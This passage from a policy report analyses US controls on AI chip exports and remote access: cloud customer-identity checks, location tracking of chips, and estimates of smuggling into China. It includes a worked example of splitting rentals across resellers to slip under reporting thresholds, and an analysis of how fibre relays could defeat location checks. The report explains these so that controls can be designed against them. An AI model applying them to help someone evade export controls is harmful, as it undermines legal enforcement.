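Enforcement is probably the hardest of these problems. BIS must handle applications, many of them before the February deadline, from five more countries and from data centres anywhere that serve Chinese customers. To catch an operator that does not apply, it would need evidence about who uses machines in another country. The agency has also distanced itself from the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its announcement, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have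 never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The US government relies on others for much of the enforcement. Suppliers and data centres must investigate their customers, and those that get it wrong risk losing access to American chips. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Large operators that need a steady supply of new chips will probably take the risk of losing access seriously, but a small company set up for a single deal may have little reason to if it doesn't expect to need a second shipment.

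The list of countries can also be criticized for including Brazil, which is not involved in any of the prosecutions described so far, while omitting Japan and Canada. Some of the servers in the Keelung case allegedly went through Japan, and Hao Global's goods left New York with Canada as their declared destination. BIS can reply that the list can grow and that the rental provision already applies everywhere. But smugglers can change routes faster than a government can amend a rule, particularly if the next country on the route is a close American ally.

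Nvidia told Dell and Super Micro to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries as the licence requirements took effect, according to Faisal. The halt also stops deliveries to honest Malaysian and Thai companies, at least until they have licences. The exemption for American buyers limits Nvidia's losses, but local cloud companies bear more of the losses. Some of the lost sales are ones the rule was meant to stop, since Chinese tenants were paying for part of the region's expansion.

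By early December, only about two weeks after the rule came into force, its clearest effects were the rise in B300 rents inside China and the surplus of B300s outside it. This suggests that some Chinese companies had begun to look for replacements at home. Companies already renting abroad can keep using those chips until 17 February, so the rule is likely to affect their plans for additional computing power before it interrupts training already under way.

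## Identity checks for cloud customers and resellers

The November 2026 rule on remote access works only if a data centre knows who owns its customers. In January 2024 BIS had proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity and ownership of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report large AI training runs.

### The proposal of January 2024

The proposal began as a measure against hackers. The Record explains that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers to give their attacks a domestic internet address, and that the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks. On 19 January 2021, President Trump responded with *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which used his emergency powers over foreign commerce to direct the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's AI order of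 October 2023 added the duties concerning resellers and AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two orders' requirements in its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

Under the proposal, a provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses before opening an account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who held at least 25% of it or had "substantial control". The provider could choose how to verify customers' identities, but it would have to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who each customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed.

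A provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent programme. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix its shortcomings had 30 days to end the relationship.

The training reports would cover foreign customers whose models might be useful for cyberattacks. Within 15 days of a deal with such a customer, the provider would tell the Commerce Department who the customer was, how it paid, which chips it would use, and roughly how many operations the training would take. Resellers would report to the provider, which would pass the information on to the department. BIS left the size threshold for reportable models to later rules.

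The proposal let the Commerce Secretary block only customers and countries linked to hacking, so a Chinese company that gave its real name could mostly have kept renting. The proposal also applied only to American providers and their resellers, and BIS excluded American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Indonesian operator that rented chips to INF Tech would have had no duties under it.

### What a provider can observe

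Two academic proposals treat the cloud provider as a checkpoint, because it knows how many chips a developer rents even if the developer keeps its plans private. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 for know-your-customer checks on buyers of computing power, and Heim, Egan and others developed the provider's role as an intermediary in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises both. Egan and Heim would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours (one chip used for one hour) and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or code.

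Heim and colleagues consider this "highly feasible" because providers already keep most of the records for billing and fraud detection. The records cover the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network connections and the power drawn. With these records and an identity check, the provider knows who is paying and how much computing that customer gets.

The purpose of a customer's computing is much harder to establish. Ansari cites software that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when they spread training over several providers. Even if the software correctly identified training, it would not show whether the model was meant for designing medicines or weapons.

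A provider can also compare a customer's stated purpose with its known business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that rents an unusual amount of computing power. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because a front company can claim a business that would explain heavy use.

### One developer and four resellers

Reselling undermines identity checks because the provider verifies only its own customer. A reseller may be a real company with real owners and a good reason to rent thousands of chips. Because the reseller pays the bill and its customers can log in through its systems, the provider may have no record of who is using the machines. If the reseller's customer also resells, the reseller may not know either.

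The 2024 proposal would have closed only part of this gap. Providers would have had to keep a copy of each reseller's written procedures, give it to the Commerce Department on request, and certify every year how many customers the reseller had and how many remained unverified. They would not have received the customers' names, except in training reports. BIS also described a foreign reseller as a company with an account at an American provider, so a second reseller that bought from the first would apparently have counted as an ordinary customer.

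Suppose the law requires providers and resellers to report any customer that uses more than 1 million chip-hours in a quarter. A developer wants 1,600 H100s for 90 days:

1,600 × 90 × 24 ≈ 3.46 million chip-hours

That is more than three times the threshold. The developer sets up four companies, and each rents 400 chips from a different reseller. The resellers rent their capacity from four different providers, each supplying 5 million chip-hours in the quarter.

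| Party | Customer in its records | Chip-hours | Report to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider | A reseller with many customers | 5 million | Names the reseller |
| Each reseller | A new company renting 400 chips | 864,000 | None |
| The regulator | Four large resellers | 20 million | Does not mention the developer |

The providers and resellers have all followed the rule. Each group of 400 chips is also well below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule. If the developer trains a single model on all four groups, the heavy traffic between them may attract attention, but each provider will see only its own end of the connection.

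### Duties that could reveal the developer

A provider could contractually require every reseller to check its customers and impose the same duty on any that resell. This would extend identity checks to the last buyer in the chain. But each reseller would have a reason to be lenient with customers it wanted to keep, and none would know what a customer was renting from other resellers.

Lower thresholds would make splitting harder. If resellers had to report at 500,000 chip-hours, all four companies in the example would appear in reports. The developer could respond by renting 200 chips from each of eight resellers, or 432,000 chip-hours apiece. At a threshold of 100,000, it would need at least 35 resellers and would probably struggle to manage that many contracts without attracting suspicion.

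Someone would still have to combine the reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information through a platform like those that financial institutions use to spot fraud. The platform could add up the four rentals only if beneficial-ownership checks had shown that the companies had the same owner. Those checks would not be enough without shared reporting, because a reseller that learned the developer's name would still see nothing unusual in a customer with 400 chips.

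Audits of capacity sold would test whether the resellers' reports were complete. An auditor would compare the chip-hours a reseller bought with those it billed to named customers. If a reseller bought 5 million and could account for only 4.1 million, somebody may have used the other 900,000 without appearing in its records, although some of the capacity may simply have stood idle. For each customer, the auditor could also estimate the total number of operations:

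number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use

At 40% of peak speed, the developer's 1,600 H100s would perform about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is about half the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An audit of this kind can reveal that a customer is missing from the records, but not that a customer gave a false name.

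Shared reporting and ownership checks together would do the most to reveal the developer, because no other duty connects the four rentals. Pass-down clauses would still be needed to get information from resellers outside US jurisdiction.

### Finding the real owner

To learn who owns a customer, a provider could follow the steps that Avellar and Grunewald recommend to chip sellers in high-risk cases. It would ask for the company's registration number, its parent companies and subsidiaries, and the names of its directors and main shareholders. It would then check the names against the Entity List and other government lists, and use a commercial database to look for undisclosed links. The main weakness is that a database with missing or outdated records may not reveal an owner behind a complicated corporate structure.

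American banks have long had to identify their customers, and they apply a similar 25% ownership test to companies. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them meets that threshold. The "substantial control" test is meant to identify whoever directs them, but it works only if the bank learns that person exists.

There are few good figures on how often banks uncover hidden owners, and the smuggling cases are not encouraging. Nothing in the public record indicates that a bank exposed Hao Global's payments from China. The company register did not show that Alice Huang was a key controller of Megaspeed, and Singapore's police had to investigate to establish this.

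A cloud provider is probably in a weaker position than a bank to check its customers. A bank can follow money in and out of a customer's account, while a provider usually sees only the payments it receives. But the provider knows how much computing the customer uses, which a bank can only guess from the size of the bills.

### Cost, privacy and the fate of the proposal

BIS estimated that its proposal would cost industry between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services. It assumed that 20 companies would need identity programmes for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the United States, although BIS thought most of those would be unaffected. Even for the high estimate, BIS assumed only 1,000 new foreign accounts per company each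 year, which seems low for the four providers that dominate the market.

Checking one account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. That cost is trivial next to the roughly $2 million a customer would pay to rent 400 H100s for 90 days at $2.35 per chip-hour. But the proposal also covered free trials and services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. Limiting the checks to large rentals of AI chips would remove most of the cost but defeat the proposal's original purpose, because a hacker may need only one cheap server.

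i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effect on users around the world who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. The records would include payment details and the times and internet addresses of log-ins. BIS did not require national identity numbers, and it told providers to restrict access to the records through encryption or other safeguards. Egan and Heim's approach also avoids inspecting customers' work.

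These replies are less convincing if companies share reports, because a central platform would hold information about many firms' customers and plans. The 2024 proposal contained a possible compromise, in which providers could improve their chances of an exemption by joining a consortium that analysed shared data without exposing identities. BIS intended the consortium to detect hackers, but a similar system might match customers across cloud companies.

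Many companies doubted the checks would work at all. Cloud providers argued that sophisticated customers would use fake identities to get past them, according to The Record. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)). A determined developer could use front companies, as in the example above, but even imperfect checks would raise its costs.

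A stronger objection was that customers could move to foreign providers. *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports concern that even honest AI developers would do so to avoid the checks. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported customer identification but wanted BIS to delay the AI reports until allies had adopted matching rules. The INF Tech and Megaspeed cases support their caution, since both involved foreign operators that the proposal would not have covered.

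Akin Gump expected BIS to issue a final rule, but in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the basis for the reseller duty and the training reports. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so BIS could still have required checks on direct customers, but it appears not to have. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the measure as proposed but not enacted. The remote-access rule of November 2026 relies instead on export licences for the chips.

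### Customer checks on H200 exports

BIS has already made customer checks a condition of one kind of export licence. Since 15 January 2026, a company that wants case-by-case review of an application to export H200s to China has had to describe the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures. It must also confirm that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to the chips.

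The applicant's list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places must include companies that operate elsewhere but whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If the buyer is a cloud company, the applicant must also verify the buyer's commitments not to pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission, and not to give a prohibited user direct or indirect access to a model trained on the chips. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, advises exporters to collect the buyer's documents and user lists before applying.

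Unlike the 2024 proposal, these conditions have no minimum size, so a prohibited user cannot escape them by dividing its rentals among four resellers. But the American exporter must rely on information from the Chinese buyer, which wants the chips and may not know its resellers' customers. The list also covers users intended at the time of the application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it.

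BIS plans to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the applicant's statements, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. Checking those statements inside a Chinese data centre would require cooperation from the buyer and probably from Beijing. There has been little chance to test the conditions, because few H200s had reached China before Nvidia halted shipments in November.

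## Tracking where chips are after sale

Sellers can use identity checks to learn who is buying or renting chips, but not whether the chips stay where the buyer said they would. Location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip is after installation, could provide that information. By early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips, and Nvidia had announced that it would make some customers use its tracking software.

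### The Chip Security Act

In 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, proposed that regulators write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, focused on location. It would have required chip makers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

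The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

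The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the tracking method. The department could use signals from the chip, inspections of the buyer's site or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This flexibility allows for data centres without an internet connection. But the department could also comply by relying on scheduled audits, the kind Company-1 allegedly prepared for with replica servers. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, similarly criticises the bill's reference to "periodic" audits, because a buyer who knows the date can prepare.

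In July, lawmakers moved the bill and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it are much more likely to become law than they would be alone. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

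Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senior lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he approved them on 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to his committee. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. On 5 December, McGuire wrote in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress would probably pass the measures by the end of the year. If it does, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the tracking requirement.

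### How a delay limits distance

The best-developed way to track a chip remotely is to measure how quickly it answers a message. Avellar and Grunewald describe a network of trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that its maker built into it, and sends back the result.
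3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature prevents another device near the server from answering in the chip's place, as long as the key stays secret.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is the speed multiplied by half the delay. For a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds:

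300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 750 km

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, at 200,000 km a second, so the limit over ordinary internet cables is 500 km.

A signal from a landmark server in Singapore to the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, would take about 13 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light, or 20 through fibre. A chip that responds in 5 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. The response time doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 500 km, but it is enough for a regulator who mainly wants to know that the chip is not in China.

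The method is cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The upper estimate is about the US price of 23 B300 servers, at $550,000 each.

### Slow replies and silent chips

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server, it could be up to 4,000 km away through fibre. It could be in Guangzhou, or just across the border in Johor on a congested network. Cables seldom run in a straight line, and the computers along the route add further delay.

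Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the check many times and use the fastest reply. Placing landmark servers close to data centres also helps. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that an owner who deliberately slowed the replies would only enlarge the area where the chip might be, and so attract suspicion. This argument holds if chips whose owners don't slow the replies nearly always produce some fast ones. In a country with poor connections, many of those chips would look just as suspicious.

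Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high but acknowledge that people could manipulate the measurements by interfering with the network or taking control of a landmark server. They suggest placing landmark servers more densely near countries with a high risk of diversion.

A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot respond to landmark servers. The servers therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, which is when most of the smuggling described in the prosecutions took place. They can detect that a chip has failed to appear at its declared site. For this to be useful, a regulator would need to set a deadline for switching on new chips, and somebody would need to investigate those that missed it.

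Chips also stop responding when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. McNulty's estimate of a 9% annual failure rate is 20 times as high. At these rates, between about five and 90 chips could fail each year in a data centre with 1,000. An owner could therefore pass off the sale of a few dozen chips as breakdowns, but not the sale of all 1,000.

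### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as a free and optional service for data centres. It shows operators where their chips are, monitors the chips' condition and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It estimates location by combining data from the servers with communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

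Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not always from Singapore. Companies such as Megaspeed had offices in both Johor and Singapore, so a regulator might still have to send someone to check which country a server is in.

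Customers are becoming less free to refuse the software. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. The announced requirement does not cover brokers or companies that buy servers for their own use.

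The software's main weakness is that the operator controls it and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove it. Nvidia would then receive no data from those chips and would have to decide whether to cut off the customer's future supplies. The threat of a cutoff would do little to deter a company set up for a single deal.

Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has published little about the results. Huang told senators that the company had deployed the software to help detect and prevent smuggling, but his written statement does not mention any diverted chips it had located. The operators who installed the software while it was optional were the least likely to be hiding anything, so a lack of detections so far would not show how well it detects smuggling.

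### What a registry would add

A landmark server can estimate where a chip is, but checking that estimate requires a record of where the chip should be. A chip registry would provide this record. It would be an official list of each advanced chip's owner and location, updated at every transfer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep such a list by serial number. They see it mainly as a basis for other checks, such as randomly selecting chips for owners to send in for examination.

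Suppose a Malaysian data centre resells forty eight-chip servers to a company in Jakarta. The seller would report the serial numbers of all 320 chips, the date of the sale and the buyer's name. The buyer would confirm the purchase, identify its owners and give the address where it planned to install the servers. Landmark servers would then check that the chips were responding from Jakarta. If the chips kept responding from Malaysia, or stopped responding, BIS would know which company to ask.

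Without the registry entry, a move to Jakarta would look like a possible diversion, and BIS would start by questioning the original buyer. The entries would also give investigators a sales history that they now have to reconstruct from invoices and bank transfers. They could see, for instance, that one small broker had bought from six different data centres in a year, even though each seller knew only about its own sale.

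The registry would depend on people telling the truth, but location checks would make some lies harder to maintain. A smuggler could register a false buyer in Jakarta, but the chips could not pass a check for that location once they were in Shenzhen. The checks would not expose a false owner who kept the chips at the registered location.

Covering every chip is harder. BIS could require reports from American exporters, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would help it collect reports of re-exports. Sales inside the United States are another gap, because the Chip Security Act's requirement, as the House committee passed it, applies only to exported chips.

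### A radio inside the chip package

Tracking over the internet depends on equipment that the chip's owner controls. In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, proposed *5G CATS*, a system that would avoid this by using mobile-phone technology and could also disable a chip.

The design puts a 5G radio, a cryptographic processor and a hardware lock in the same sealed package as the AI chip. Each approved data centre has a private 5G base station run by a licensed telecoms company. At random times, a verifier sends a challenge through the base station. The chip returns a sealed reply that names the base station it is using, and the verifier compares this with the telecoms company's records. If the reply is valid and arrives in time, the chip receives a "lease" to keep computing for a limited period. If the lease runs out, the chip stops until it passes another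 check.

The main threat is an owner who moves the chip to a forbidden country and relays its messages to the approved base station through a long fibre cable. The relay adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip for every kilometre. To catch it, the verifier needs a time limit close to the fastest honest reply, because any slack can hide extra cable:

hidden distance = speed in fibre × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

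Even without a relay, reply times on an ordinary 5G network vary a lot, because the chip has to wait its turn to transmit. In the engineers' simulation, the difference between the time limit and the fastest reply was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 km. A faster 5G service designed for industrial machines cut the difference to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km.

| Length of relay | Checks failed on the faster service |
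|---|---|
| 50 km | 1% |
| 150 km | 27% |
| 250 km | 99% |
| 300 km or more | 100% |

On ordinary 5G, the verifier rejected only 0.4% of checks when the relay was 1,000 km long, and rejected all of them only once it reached 2,000 km. The difference matters most near a border. On the faster service, a relay from China to Singapore would be far too long to hide, but one to Hanoi, less than 200 km from China, might not be.

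The engineers set the time limit so that about one in a thousand replies from honest chips would arrive too late. A lock that permanently shut down a chip after one late reply would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, none of the 20 would have stopped for longer than one check. The verifier would report a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. This rule caught all 20 chips with a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 checks.

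Nobody has built the system. The simulation had a single chip 300 metres from its base station with no other traffic, whereas a real base station might serve thousands. The engineers tested the leases by replaying the simulated delays, but did not simulate the comparison with the telecoms company's records. They assumed that an owner could not break into the chip's package and that the telecoms company was honest. It is also unclear how to set the time limit at a real site without the owner interfering.

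The design would need a new kind of chip package and a private base station at every site, so it could not meet the bill's one-year deadline. Location checks based on internet delay are less precise but need only software and landmark servers.

### Objections and replies

Trade groups say the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions that the company could do it, although they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

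The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It also objects to the industry's demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, because chip makers have little reason to deploy tracking worldwide until the law requires it. Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the industry's case, because the software is on 100,000 chips and so is past the prototype stage. However, this deployment does not show how well tracking works against owners who try to defeat it.

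A mandatory tracking feature could also introduce a security flaw into every new chip, which hackers could then exploit. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that an earlier draft of the bill required the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the mandated features created no exploitable weaknesses. A legal duty cannot guarantee secure software, but a feature that does very little carries less risk. A delay check needs only a signed reply and does not have to read the customer's data or models.

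Chinese officials suspect that tracking could hide other controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches. A year later Congress moved the chip measures into the defence bill, and Beijing objected again, this time saying they threatened global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

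Supporters can answer that a location check shows where a chip is but cannot turn the chip off. The draft that CSIS analysed did not require "kill switches", and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. But Foster's original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting, and 5G CATS would stop chips from running, so Chinese buyers have some reason to think that tracking might be a first step towards disabling chips. They would find it hard to verify an American promise not to go further.

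Such suspicion could cost American companies sales, both in China and among customers elsewhere who do not want a foreign government to know where their servers are. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. The loss in China would be small for now, since Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s there. In Southeast Asia, tracking might help sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were slowing business with honest customers, and that he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

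Older chips are a more lasting limitation. Nvidia's service for checking a chip's identity remotely works on the H100's generation and on Blackwell, but not on the A100. H100s already in use could receive the feature through a software update, but anyone who smuggled them to China would not install it. Tracking would therefore mostly cover new sales at first and become more useful as owners replace their current chips.

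### Which diversions tracking would have revealed

Investigators reconstructed the smuggling cases months or years later from shipping and payment records. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the chips themselves sent back no information. A rule could instead require every exported H100 or newer chip to respond from its registered site within two months of delivery and once a week after that.

| Case | What the checks would have shown | Earliest sign | What happened |
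|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (alleged) | No replies from Company-1's sites | By about July 2025 for servers sent to China that spring | Prosecutors announced charges in March 2026 |
| Keelung (alleged) | No replies from Chief Telecom's data centre | Two months after the first delivery | Coast guard photographed servers in May 2026 |
| Megaspeed (disputed) | How many imported chips were running, and roughly where | Two months after each delivery | The number of missing chips is still unknown |
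| Hao Global's first order (guilty plea) | Nothing, because the declared sale was domestic | None | Agents detained part of the second order in February 2025 |
| Janford's A100s (alleged) | Nothing, because the chips are too old | None | Law enforcement stopped two later shipments |
| INF Tech in Jakarta (lawful when reported) | All the chips in the right place | None | Reporters traced the rental |

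Tracking would have helped most with the Super Micro servers. Replica servers cannot sign a reply, so new labels and a friendly auditor would not have been enough. Company-1 could have said that the servers were in storage, but after two months it would have had to switch them on. The warning would have come before the compliance team's count in August 2025 and about five months before the Commerce Department's visit.

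In the Keelung case, Flying Tiger's order began with only two servers. If more than two months passed before the next 64 shipped, Nvidia and Super Micro could have withheld them when the first two failed to respond. Prosecutors have not published the delivery dates.

Investigators still don't know how many of Megaspeed's chips went to which data centres, and McGuire argues that they need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out. The checks would have provided this information. A registry would have included the servers Megaspeed bought from Inspur's American subsidiary as well as those it bought through other channels.

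Weekly checks would also catch servers that smugglers switch on in a third country before moving them to China, a practice a supplier described to 财经杂志. These chips would pass the first checks and then fail later ones. Smugglers can fly a server to Hong Kong within a week, so BIS would probably learn of the move too late to recover the shipment, but early enough to warn sellers about the buyer's next order.

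The requirement would also have exposed Hao Global if it had covered domestic sales. The two-month period for its first order would have ended in January 2025, the month Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit on its second order.

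## How many chips have been smuggled

There is no count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the number from criminal cases, news reports and the size of the resale market. The most detailed estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

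A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, from diversion cases and from resale.

### The alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Main basis |
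|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | News reports |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | 15,600 | Singapore fraud charges |
| Brokers called Leslie Zhou, William and Mike | 9,200 | 9,200 | News reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US indictment |
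| A student and a Shenzhen merchant | 66 | 21 | News reports |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power, so the total depends heavily on two unproven allegations. The list excludes attempts known to have failed, so it includes only 1,776 chips for Hao Global, although Hsu's plea covered more than 7,000 that he exported or tried to export.

### A calculation by hand

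Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some smuggling never becomes public. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, and that about 25% of diverted computing power has come to light. Applying both figures to the whole list gives:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100-equivalents

The full model's median for this route is much lower, at about 530,000, mainly because it does not take the two largest cases at face value. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find. With the middle of each range, and 30,000 for the other cases, the calculation becomes:

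(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. Its median depends on how probability is spread across each range, as well as on the midpoints. This could explain the remaining gap of 80,000, for instance if the model gives a small diversion by Megaspeed a higher probability than a large one.

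The lower limit for Super Micro is open to question because prosecutors quantified only $510 million of diversion. But they also allege that "most" of the servers went to China, which supports a minimum of half. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The reported buyer was in Thailand, which has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

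### How much smuggling comes to light

Epoch AI gives two 90% ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Both have a median of about 25%, so the discrepancy barely affects the central estimate, but it does matter at the low end. The table repeats the second calculation at different detection rates, with and without Megaspeed.

| Detection rate | H100-equivalents | If Megaspeed diverted nothing |
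|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 135,000 |

Changing the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, a far larger effect than removing Megaspeed, the second-largest case.

The 25% figure comes partly from analogies with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, as the Super Micro case allegedly did. Large schemes may also be harder to hide, in which case investigators could find most of the smuggled chips even if they missed most of the smugglers.

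Other evidence suggests that few smuggled chips are detected. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that BIS spent only about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024. A single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Ukrainian soldiers have recovered American chips from captured Russian weapons, which helped researchers trace smuggling to Russia, but nobody collects comparable evidence inside China.

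The detection rate also changes as new cases emerge. If investigators discover another 50,000 smuggled chips, the total may be larger than researchers thought, or researchers may now know about more of it. An estimate that only a quarter of smuggling is detected therefore doesn't justify adding 200,000 to the total.

### Vendors multiplied by sales

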